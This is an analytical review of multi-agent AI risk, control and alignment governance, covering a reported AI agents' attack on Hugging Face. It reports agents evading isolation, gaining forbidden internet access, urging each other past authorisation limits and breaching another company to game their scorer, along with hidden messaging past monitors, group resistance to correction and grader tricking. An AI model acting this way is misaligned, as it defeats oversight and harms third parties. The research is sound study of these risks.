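Assigning legal liability falls almost entirely under governance, and Hammond and colleagues identify two difficulties with it. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent could reasonably have foreseen a harm, perhaps nobody is liable. If several agents contributed, a court also has to divide the responsibility. The existing rule of joint and several liability can help with this, since it lets a victim recover the full damages from any one of the responsible parties, but only after a court has decided who is responsible for each agent.

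### The space given to safety, governance and ethics

The report ends by discussing what multi-agent risks mean for AI safety, governance and ethics. Governance gets a little over two pages, ethics a little under two, and safety less than one and a half. But the preceding 33 pages on failure modes and risk factors are mostly technical, as are all three new experiments. In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues call this three-way division "somewhat artificial and not always helpful".

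"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" argues that governance is necessary because many multi-agent risks are collective action problems. Everyone would benefit from a solution, but nobody has enough reason to provide it, so private companies are unlikely to do enough by themselves. The report's governance proposals are less developed than its technical ones. It suggests that restrictions on developing or deploying multi-agent systems could be useful, but says it "remains to be seen" what the restrictions should involve and whether they are feasible.

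One of the report's governance proposals contradicts its section on collusion. The proposal concerns tick size, the smallest amount by which a price can change in a financial market. In the section on collusion, Hammond and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cartea and colleagues as showing that a larger tick size can obstruct collusion. In the governance section, they cite the same study for the suggestion that a smaller tick size may reduce the incentive to collude.

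On safety, Hammond and colleagues mostly ask researchers to reconsider existing plans. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another, and they fail if the two collude. Very few studies have tested whether the proposals withstand collusion, Hammond and colleagues note, although some researchers think developers can easily prevent it by restricting how the systems communicate or by training them differently. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26% of the time while an equally capable model monitored the exchange, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5.

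The ethics section discusses using a single AI system to serve several principals who disagree, which Critch and Krueger had treated as a technical subject. Hammond and colleagues give this one paragraph, call it "pluralistic alignment", and describe it as a partial solution to getting separate agents to cooperate. They point to voting theory as a source of methods, but also cite researchers who argue that combining people's preferences is neither necessary nor sufficient. The hospital whose surgeons, nurses and patients share one scheduling system falls mostly outside the report because only one agent is involved.

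Another ethical problem is that small unfairnesses can add up. Suppose two charities each have one grant to give, and the same two people, equally deserving, apply to both. If each charity's system tosses a coin, half the time one person gets both grants and the other gets none. The systems could avoid this by coordinating to give each person one grant. But a competition authority might object if two universities coordinated their financial aid offers in the same way.

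### Whose interests make cooperation collusion

The abstract describes the three failure modes as "based on agents' incentives", but incentives alone cannot identify collusion. Suppose two delivery drivers each have an agent that negotiates with the same company, and the agents agree to refuse any job that pays less than $20. The drivers gain at the company's expense. If the agents of two delivery companies agree never to charge less than $20, the companies gain at their customers' expense. The incentives can be identical in the two cases, including each party's temptation to undercut the other. Yet many countries let employees bargain together while forbidding companies to fix prices, and people disagree about which rule should apply to self-employed drivers.

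Hammond and colleagues write in their executive summary that the failure modes depend on the intended behaviour of the system as well as on incentives, and they describe collusion as arising where "we do not want agents cooperating". In his talk, Hammond said that the first question to ask about any group of agents is whether we want them to cooperate. But that leaves open who "we" are, just as Dafoe and colleagues' definition of cooperation left open who counts as a party.

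Secrecy is not a reliable test either. Collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, but workers trying to form a union may also have good reason to meet in secret. The report points out that existing laws, another possible standard, may not yet apply to AI systems that learn to collude without anyone intending it.

The same judgement affects the other two failure modes, since both assume that cooperation would be good. If two fraudsters' agents cannot agree on how to divide the proceeds, they have failed to cooperate, but few people would want researchers to help them agree. Technical work can show that agents are coordinating, and the report cites a general measure of collusion, based on information theory, that researchers could apply to any kind of model. It would detect both the drivers' agreement and the companies', but a court or legislature would still have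 to decide which one to stop.

In a later study, Idowu and colleagues call this difficulty the "boundary problem" between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation. They compare AI systems with human institutions that limit collusion, such as penalties, audits and leniency for whistleblowers, and list the boundary problem among the open challenges in applying these methods to AI. *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion*, a 2026 paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, cites their study.

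### Whether multi-agent risk is a separate category

Researchers in other fields have mostly adopted the report's categories. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) calls the report perhaps the most comprehensive review of the risks and draws on it for examples of unlawful or harmful behaviour by groups of AI agents. A survey of safety tests, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), makes multi-agent risk a separate category because single-agent tests cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or information leaks between agents.

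By its own criterion, the report should exclude risks that arise in essentially the same way with one system, but two of its experiments may show such risks. One person could have a single chatbot rewrite an article eight times and lose just as many facts. The model that tricked its grader resembles the single robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that disabled its own vision to avoid finding a mess. The driving experiment meets the criterion more clearly, since either driver could have cleared the road if the other had followed the same rule.

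The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. Anderson argues that safety in individual agents often doesn't carry over to groups, and that the group made the agents' misbehaviour worse. But he acknowledges that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Part of the explanation may therefore be ordinary misalignment in many copies of the same system. To separate this from the effect of the group, researchers could run the same number of agents with the same resources but no way to communicate, and compare the harm.

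Some evidence for the separate category does not depend on that attack. Anderson cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond's result that agents which accept correction individually can resist it as a group. For example, each agent might stop when told to, but only after passing its task to another. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. If such results hold up in realistic settings, even someone who thinks most harm begins with individual agents would have a reason to test groups.

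### Whether institutions need more room

*Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (2026) accepts the three failure modes but divides them differently between technical and governance work. It treats miscoordination as a proper failure, because the agents do not reach their own objectives, and holds that engineers can reduce it with shared standards and better error handling. Conflict and collusion, however, can be the best choices available to agents that maximise their own utility. The paper argues that, under certain conditions, such agents will inevitably conflict or collude regardless of their safety training, and it proposes governing them through institutions.

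If this is right, Hammond and colleagues paid too little attention to institutions, since most of their directions for conflict and collusion are technical. They say they wrote about what they knew, which explains the imbalance but does not show that the technical directions will work. However, the argument in *Institutional AI* is too strong. An agent's best choice depends on what other agents can observe and what they can commit to. Letting programs read each other's code is a technical change, and it can make cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma without changing what either player wants.

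Miscoordination also depends on institutions more than the argument implies. Engineers can write a standard for which way every car should move for an ambulance, but it works only if manufacturers adopt it, and each may prefer its own. A standards body or a government may have to choose one.

Lawyers have taken the report's categories further into governance. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), which discusses AI agents that deal with copyrighted works, treats the report's failure modes as the "normative foundation for intervention", or the reason intervention is justified. The failure modes can support an argument for intervention only after someone has decided which cooperation is desirable. If publishers' agents jointly refused to license articles below a certain price, AI developers might call it collusion, while the publishers might compare it to the societies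 that collect royalties for musicians. Whether the agents had failed would depend on which description was right under copyright and competition law.

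## Other reports on multi-agent risk, 2025 and 2026

Hammond and colleagues sorted failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Other researchers writing about multi-agent risk in 2025 and 2026 paid more attention to who controls the agents. A company that runs every agent in a system can fix many problems by redesigning the system or giving an order. When the agents belong to different companies, someone first has to get them to accept common rules.

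### Agents inside one organisation

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, began with the simplest case in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). The report studies "governed" systems, in which one organisation controls the configuration and deployment of every agent. When a company hires someone, for example, its personnel agent may need to ask an IT agent to open an account and a finance agent to set up their pay. All three agents work for the company, so there is only one principal.

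Like Hammond and colleagues, Reid and colleagues warn that safe agents can form an unsafe group. They describe six ways in which a governed system can fail. One agent's error can spread to others that accept it without checking. Agents can misread each other's messages, or make wrong assumptions about what another agent knows. Agents built on similar models can share a weakness, and agents may also agree with each other too readily. Finally, agents with separate goals can produce a poor result for the organisation as a whole.

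To find out how likely these failures are, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and only gradually exposing the system to real work. Researchers understand language models too poorly to rely on any single test, so an organisation should look for agreement between several kinds of evidence.

Reid and colleagues take their division of labour from ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. They cover how to identify and analyse risks, but leave the organisation to evaluate whether a risk is acceptable. For example, if a test showed that the agents open the wrong account for one new employee in 200, the company would have to decide whether that is good enough, and a bank may decide differently from a football club. This division resembles the one between technical and governance work because it separates measurement from decision, but here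 a manager can make and carry out the decision without a treaty or a new law.

The institute's follow-up report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), shows that much of the remaining work is engineering. It gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain English. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. The remedy is a form with a field for each necessary detail, which the company can simply require both agents to use. If the departure airport is blank, the booking agent asks for it.

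The remedy addresses a common problem. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems.

They also warn against relying on agents to check each other. They cite Kim and colleagues, who evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company that accepts any answer two models agree on would therefore catch only about 40% of the cases where both are wrong. Using more varied models or instructing an agent to disagree may help.

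Other remedies come from ordinary management. Organisations already limit what each employee can do, keep records, and prevent employees from approving their own payment requests. Reid and colleagues want them to extend these practices to agents and to name someone answerable for each agent. They acknowledge that the comparison with employees has limits. Agents can act faster than a supervisor can read, a design flaw can appear in every copy of an agent, and the threat of dismissal does not deter an agent.

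Restricting the scope to one organisation therefore removes the problem of enforcing an agreement between independent parties, but people inside the organisation may still disagree. The hospital with a single scheduling system, for example, controls it fully but still has to weigh its users' claims. The 2025 report also focuses on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, because Reid and colleagues thought unreliability caused most of the risk to organisations at the time.

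### When agents cross a company's boundary

The 2026 report extends the analysis to agents with different owners. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned it and released it as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust |
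|---|---|---|
| **Singular** | One organisation | It deployed all the agents |
| **Federated** | The participating organisations together, or a mediator such as a marketplace | Everyone has accepted the same rules |
| **Open** | No central authority, though participants may adopt shared standards | Only what each side can verify |

Suppose an insurer's agent asks a repair garage's agent for an estimate. A form can ensure that the estimate lists every part and price, but the garage's agent can fill in every field and still overcharge. The insurer can't retrain the garage's agent. It can refuse to deal with the garage, or both can join a platform that audits estimates and expels cheats. A technical remedy that was sufficient inside one company needs the support of an institution when the agents belong to different companies.

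A company may not notice that it has left the singular tier. Reid and colleagues point out that a system designed to serve human customers starts interacting with an outside agent as soon as a customer uses one to communicate with it.

For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who can act. They therefore mainly distinguish what an organisation can do alone from what it can do only with others, and both categories include technical and governance work. Where no existing body can deal with a risk, they describe the gap but make no policy recommendations. For example, they report that agents lack an identity standard but do not say whether governments should legislate for one.

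Their scope also excludes a central difficulty, which is that a human principal may break the agreed rules. In the insurance example, the garage's owner may decide to cheat, and the agent may faithfully carry out that decision. Clifton's work on commitment starts from parties like this owner. Leaving such parties out makes a federation of companies look easier to govern than it probably would be.

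There was also little experience to draw on. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and other companies, and found that organisations rarely connected agents deliberately, even within a single organisation. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time.

Broader reviews treat interacting agents more briefly. According to Reid and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, finds that failures by agents are distinctive because people have fewer chances to intervene, and that interactions between agents add further risks. Both findings apply whether the agents have one principal or many. The report gathers scientific evidence and, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, makes no specific policy recommendations. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists infrastructure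 and institutions for agents under "societal resilience", while a companion report on managing the risks of agents puts "multi-agent stability" under testing and deployment.

### Markets designed for agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from a network of agents that no single company controls. They argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses them, while a coordinator assigns the work and writes the report. Businesses have a reason to build such networks because a cheap specialist agent is often good enough. Standard communication protocols make it easier for the agents to find each other.

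This could happen without anyone intending it, and it might go unnoticed at first. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but there may be no clear moment when a patchwork comes into existence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, over a wide enough range of subjects. The financial example is weak evidence that this will happen, since one agent with the same tools could do all the jobs. The hypothesis depends on specialists remaining cheaper, or on groups continuing to do things that the best single agent can't.

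A patchwork could arise inside one company, but Tomašev and colleagues mainly discuss markets where agents have many owners and therefore many principals. An earlier paper by Tomašev and others, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), warned that the world was heading by default towards a vast, unplanned agent economy that was open to the human economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes designing markets deliberately, keeping them apart from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and controlling everything that passes in or out.

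The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues has four layers of defence: the rules of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They class the market's rules as technical work because the rules are part of its software, and liability law, insurance and international agreements as governance work because these operate outside the market and supply an authority that the software lacks.

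Under one of the market's rules, agents pay for the harm they cause others. Suppose an agent earns 2 by adding a repetitive summary to a shared database, and the clutter costs 50 other agents 0.1 each, or 5 in total. A fee of 5 would deter the agent from adding the summary. Software can calculate such a fee from how closely the new text resembles what is already there, although Tomašev and colleagues concede that repetition is sometimes useful. Someone still has to estimate the harm, and an owner whose agent pays the fee has an incentive to dispute the estimate.

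Another rule requires an agent to deposit a bond before important work. The agent loses the bond if an AI overseer decides it misbehaved. Like the regulator's fine in the game between two firms, the bond has to be larger when detection is unreliable, and honest agents bear part of the cost. Suppose an agent could gain 10 by cutting corners, and the overseer catches 20% of cheats but also confiscates the bonds of 5% of honest agents. The bond then has to exceed about 67 to deter cheating, and an honest agent loses more than 3 per job on average. Small firms may be unable to afford the bond.

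These protocols can collect fees and seize deposits automatically, but they can't establish their own authority. A cryptographic key can show that two messages came from the same agent, but somebody still has to check which company owns the agent, exclude companies that lie about it, and hear appeals. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the AI judges and suggest that governments license private auditors and insurers, which would compete to certify agents. Auditors may compete for clients by being lenient, so the government would have to supervise them too.

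Tomašev and colleagues accept that their framework needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people or the patchwork itself might capture it. This weakens the case for several layers of defence. If each of four layers independently misses one failure in ten, only one failure in 10,000 gets past them all, but if someone who captures the market's administration can disable three of the layers, one in ten gets through. Tomašev and colleagues call for ways to keep the administrators accountable but do not say what these would be.

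The market also depends on companies joining it, but they can avoid the cost of bonds, fees and safety checks by sending their agents to deal on the open internet. Tomašev and colleagues recognise a version of this problem inside the market, where safer agents may lose business because they are slower and more expensive. They hope buyers will pay more for certified agents. Where buyers won't, perhaps because the harm falls on someone else, a law would have to make certification compulsory.

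Tomašev and colleagues nonetheless think that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because regulators can monitor transactions more easily than they can interpret a model's internal workings. This is plausible as long as someone monitors the channels the agents use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

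Wijk and colleagues found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, often because some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks but produced information for the others. Agents also weakened each other's restraint. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent pauses after recognising that its plan is unauthorised, and another tells it to go ahead and sets a deadline of six minutes.

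The attack is evidence that multi-agent risk can arise under a single developer. All the agents worked for OpenAI, which did not want them to attack anyone, so the cause was not a conflict between principals. Hugging Face was an outsider that suffered harm, and better bargaining between the two companies would not have prevented it.

The design of the test was part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. An organisation can address this by removing broken tasks or by rewarding agents for reporting that they are stuck.

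Another part was a failure of communication among people. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw in late May that agents were leaving messages and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or how much it mattered, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI controlled every agent and so had the reach that Reid and colleagues attribute to a single organisation, but the people with the authority to act did not have all the information. Critch and Krueger had made good internal organisation a condition for treating an institution as one stakeholder.

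OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out mostly technical responses: stronger isolation, more monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work, and more training against such behaviour. The main organisational response is a common incident procedure whose severity levels determine who must act. Some changes are both technical and organisational, since a detector is of little use if nobody has permission to stop an expensive experiment. For the most severe alerts, the monitoring system contacts staff at any hour, and they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on handling dangerous capabilities.

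OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a weak test, because the company had refined its monitoring with hindsight. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), researchers said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

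CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena. OpenAI set the scope of the independent investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack. The company could also remove any non-public information from the published report. Outsiders therefore have independent evidence about how the agents behaved but must rely largely on OpenAI for information about its managers' conduct.

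A commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigation called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, and suggested that the law require it after serious incidents. Wijk and colleagues thought that OpenAI had set an excellent precedent by inviting them in. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from doing the same had affected some of their editing decisions. A legal duty to admit investigators would remove much of that pressure.

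The attack also raises a problem for designed markets. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide some of the market's monitoring criteria so that agents cannot behave just well enough to avoid an alarm. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test scored them. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. Secrecy about the scoring did not stop them from trying to game it, and gave them a reason to break into another company's systems.

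## Proposals to redraw the line between technical and governance work

OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face combined technical and organisational changes. Some researchers had argued long before the attack that no safety work is purely technical, or that engineers who combine people's values in one system make political decisions. Others accept the distinction between technical and governance work but want a separate category for technical work that supports governance.

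### Whether any safety work is purely technical

In 2020 and 2021, Critch argued that progress in aligning one system with one user would lead companies to release powerful systems sooner. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he extended this concern to all technical safety research. He told researchers who hoped to stop worrying about corporate ethics and geopolitics that no field is certain to help humanity.

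His argument starts with misuse. A system that obeys its user will also obey a user who wants help building a more dangerous system. Tools for understanding the inside of a model help developers build the next one faster. A truthful system will give truthful answers to someone trying to make unsafe AI. Whether any of these advances makes people safer depends on who gets it and how they use it.

Critch then argues that research labelled "safety" does not always make humanity safer. It almost always speeds up AI development, partly because companies also use it to build their own programming tools faster. But faster development could sometimes reduce the danger, because advanced AI that arrives later could suddenly use the enormous stock of computing power that companies had accumulated by then.

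Critch advises researchers to work out how people, companies and governments would use their results, and he does not list safe topics. Suppose a new method cuts the chance that an AI system escapes human control from 10% to 8%, but also leads to earlier releases, which raise the chance of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 4%. The total risk falls by about one percentage point. If the chance of misuse rose to 6% instead, the total risk would increase by about one point. Engineers may be able to estimate the effect on control by testing systems, but the effect on misuse depends on how companies compete and what governments allow.

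Several commenters thought that researchers could often manage without such a forecast. One wrote that almost no human misuse could be worse than a superintelligent system that nobody controlled. If so, better control is worth having even if the estimate of misuse is very rough. But the same commenter expected most futures with controllable AI to end with humanity nearly extinct and a few people ruling the rest, and so considered technical safety necessary but far from sufficient.

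Another commenter said that Critch's conclusion depended on the definition of alignment. If an obedient system destroys the world on its user's orders, one could say that alignment succeeded and something else went wrong. Researchers could then reasonably work on obedience without tracking every use of it, if they expected the work to help on average. The commenter accepted Critch's literal claim that such work was not certain to help. A third commenter mocked the essay by listing the "myth" that ball bearings are perfect spheres, arguing that every general statement is an approximation and that the question is whether "safety research makes people safer" is a good one.

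Other commenters looked for exceptions. One suggested aligning AI with human flourishing rather than with whatever its user wants. Critch shared that goal but replied that, without a social model of how people would use the results, nobody could check whether a line of research served it. Someone else observed that people lack good social models even of old technologies. This is a serious problem for Critch's advice, because a researcher with a bad forecast may choose no better than one who ignores social effects and picks the topic with the largest direct benefit.

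Another proposed exception was public demonstrations of danger, such as BadLlama, which got around the safeguards on Meta's Llama models. Someone replied that such work helps because the researchers publish it. A disreputable company could use the same knowledge privately to get around the safeguards. This exchange supports Critch, because people choose whether to publish a technique.

Critch's argument undermines a division of responsibility in which engineers make a tool and leave its effects to someone else. It does not move the line between technical and governance work if work is sorted by its product, because a tool for understanding models is technical work no matter who uses it.

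*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a related argument about systems in use. It applies the ideas of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, which has studied accidents in partly automated systems for decades. The paper's core assumption is that engineers can't make an AI system safe through model or algorithm design alone, because safety also depends on where people use the system, whom it affects and what institutions surround it. For example, a hospital's scheduling system might pass every test and still endanger patients after managers dismiss the clerk who used to catch its mistakes.

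This view can also lead to better technical methods. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* applies it to language models and recommends that people negotiate safety criteria in the setting where they use a model. The paper also praises a training method that shows people the simulated consequences of an interaction before they rate it.

David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, describes the danger of partly solving alignment in a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and the pressure to deploy it becomes enormous, even though the system is still not trustworthy. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger". He also doubts that full alignment would be enough. He expects alignment with a system's developer to concentrate power in very few hands, and alignment with its users to produce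 something like anarchy, unless society adapts its norms in time.

### How much the word "safety" should cover

If safety depends on a system's surroundings, one response is to include those surroundings in the field. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made this case in "AI safety on whose terms?" (2023). According to Lazar's summary of the article, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrow technical approach and called for more "sociotechnical" work, which studies an AI system's risks as part of the social and technical systems around it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also favours a broad field, in which researchers would judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, including work on bias, misinformation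 and privacy, which the field has tended to treat as marginal.

Others think a broad definition hides real differences. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who accused people of deliberately confusing preventing human extinction with questions about who appears in AI-generated pictures. Critch wants researchers to think more about society, but he similarly warns that people build large alliances by letting words such as "safety" and "alignment" stand for several concerns at once.

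"Alignment" may already have lost much of its meaning. *Scopes of Alignment* (2025) calls it an "empty signifier" and repeats a joke that its definition now covers the entire history of technology. Arguments about neglected work need narrower terms, because a funder who sees that $100 million went to "AI safety" cannot tell whether anyone studied conflict between AI systems.

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges that the two camps have clashed over priorities. It finds that both want AI to have good effects and proposes research where they overlap. This requires them to cooperate on particular projects, but not to agree on what "safety" means.

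### Whose values an AI system should serve

The political objection would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, divides alignment into the technical question of how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them and the normative question of which values to build in. He criticises what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical part first and load in any values they like later. If this were true, engineers could do their work without taking a political position.

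Gabriel's first reason for doubt is that a technical method may suit some values better than others. A reinforcement learner maximises a total score, much as utilitarians want to maximise total happiness. Rights are harder to fit into this approach. Suppose a hospital could treat three extra patients by cancelling an operation it has promised to a fourth. A system that maximised the number of patients treated would cancel the operation, even if the fourth patient had a right to it. Engineers can add the right as a constraint, but Gabriel noted in 2020 that the most promising methods needed a complete specification of the constraint in advance and even then tended to satisfy it only approximately. His point has probably weakened since, because developers now train language models on principles written in ordinary language, which are easier to replace.

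Gabriel also argues that engineers cannot avoid choosing values by having a system learn from people. Someone has to select the moral expert the system will imitate, or decide whether its data should include the behaviour of clearly unethical people. Data about what people do cannot show what they ought to do. He concludes that there are "limits to what can be done by technologists alone". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of influential work, observes that researchers often pursue "value alignment" without specifying what they mean by human values.

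Gabriel wants a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept. He doesn't think it would be enough for philosophers to discover the true moral theory, because reasonable people would still disagree with it, and a system built on it would impose some people's values on others.

One way to choose principles for AI is to start with those that people in many cultures already support for their own reasons, such as human rights. But the most widely accepted rights, such as protection from violence, leave many decisions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Another way, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel suggests that they might want AI to benefit the worst-off most. People could also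 discuss and vote on principles, which would give the result a legitimacy that a thought experiment can't, because they would actually have endorsed it.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that every technological system is inherently political and proposes formal channels for dissent before, during and after decisions about values. Gabriel and Ghazavi noted in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) that cases with one person and one agent dominated technical discussion. Questions about politics and dissent seldom arose in those cases.

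Mathematics can still contribute to the political argument. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports on a two-day meeting at Stanford in November 2023, where MIT computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Under mild assumptions, a system that pursues only some of the things a person cares about eventually makes that person's situation arbitrarily bad, because it keeps sacrificing the things its goal omits.

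Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the same result applies to several people who each care about something different. At the hospital with a single scheduling system, for example, surgeons might want convenient operating times, nurses might want rest between shifts, and patients might want short waits. A system trained only on the views of surgeons and nurses could keep improving both groups' schedules by making patients wait longer, which would leave the patients worse off than before.

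Audience members questioned how well this applies to real systems, because the proof assumes that the concerns are independent. If nurses dislike long queues, for example, their views will partly protect patients. The result is still a good reason to consult everyone a system affects, but it doesn't determine how much each group's wishes should count.

### Using voting theory to combine people's values

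Developers already combine people's views, although they may not think of it as voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their judgements. Those predictions serve as rewards for the first model.

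The method assumes that everyone judges by the same standard, apart from random errors. When people's standards differ, the second model still gives each answer a single score, but nobody has deliberately chosen how to weigh one person's view against another's. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make this choice openly, using social choice theory.

Suppose nine people rank three possible answers from a chatbot. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, B, A. If the answer with the most first places wins, A wins with four. But five people prefer B to A, and seven prefer B to C, so B beats each of the other answers in a head-to-head comparison. The Borda count, which gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last, also picks B. B gets (4 × 1) + (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 12 points, while A gets 8 and C gets 7.

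Even better voting rules than counting first places can choose different answers from the same votes. Counting first places is arguably a bad rule, since it chooses an answer that most people rank last, and exposing such defects is one of the main uses of social choice theory. Conitzer and colleagues show how better rules can differ with an example of 23 voters: four rank the options A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The table compares both groups.

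| Rule | How it picks a winner | Nine people | 23 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plurality** | Most first places | A | B |
| **Pairwise majority** | Beats every other option one against one | B | None |
| **Borda count** | Most points | B | C |
| **Instant runoff** | Repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places | B | A |
| **Ranked pairs** | Ignores the narrowest majority if majorities form a cycle | B | B |

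In the larger group, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so each option loses to another option. What result each voting rule gives for these rankings can be worked out mathematically, but whoever chooses the rule decides which voters get their way.

Which options are offered can also change the result. Suppose the developer also shows the original nine people two slightly worse rewordings of A, and everyone ranks both just below A. With five options, the Borda count gives 4 points for first place, down to 0 for last. A now gets 26 points and B gets 22, so A wins although nobody has changed their mind. Under plurality, a rewording can hurt A instead. If A's four supporters split equally between A and one rewording, B wins with three first places. Pairwise majority picks B in both cases.

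Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard ways of learning from human feedback implicitly use the Borda count, a voting rule whose result can change when similar options are added. This matters in practice because language models often produce several similar answers. A developer's choice of sample answers could therefore influence what a model learns, even unintentionally.

One proposal is to have a panel rank the answers to each question, then combine the rankings by an explicit rule before any training. A developer could instead train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine the predictions for a representative sample. Either method would let people see the rule and argue about it.

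Conitzer and colleagues do not claim that social choice theory will end the argument. Developers still have to decide whose views to collect and whether, for example, experienced evaluators should count for more than others. They leave the legal and political side of such decisions to future research. Gabriel had already written that social choice processes seem unable to settle "deeper questions about standing, measurement, and aggregation", where standing means whose views count. This is compatible with Conitzer and colleagues' argument that developers need a method for combining views, because Gabriel's point is that such a method is not enough.

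If people disagree too deeply to share a system, each group could have its own. But Conitzer and colleagues warn that these systems may have to interact and could come into conflict. In Critch and Krueger's terms, separate systems replace a multi/single problem with a multi/multi one. Conitzer and colleagues hope that cooperative AI will help but think it might be best to avoid creating systems with competing goals. They add that separate systems may sometimes be infeasible, as when a national government needs one system for all its citizens.

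Later work on social choice still addresses the political question. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that identifies when alignment methods provably violate desirable properties of a voting rule. Like Gabriel, it describes alignment as a search for fair principles that account for people's different values. Shallow Review's *Aligned to who?* lists Lazar and Conitzer under the same research agenda, which it estimates has the equivalent of only 5 to 15 full-time researchers.

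### Who runs the consultation

AI companies have tried to consult the public. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic told the Stanford workshop about a project in which a representative sample of 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a language model. The researchers trained one model on the rules that received enough support and another on rules written by the company. Valenzuela and Harding report that the two models performed equally well, and that the one trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Audience members worried that keeping only widely supported rules would favour the majority.

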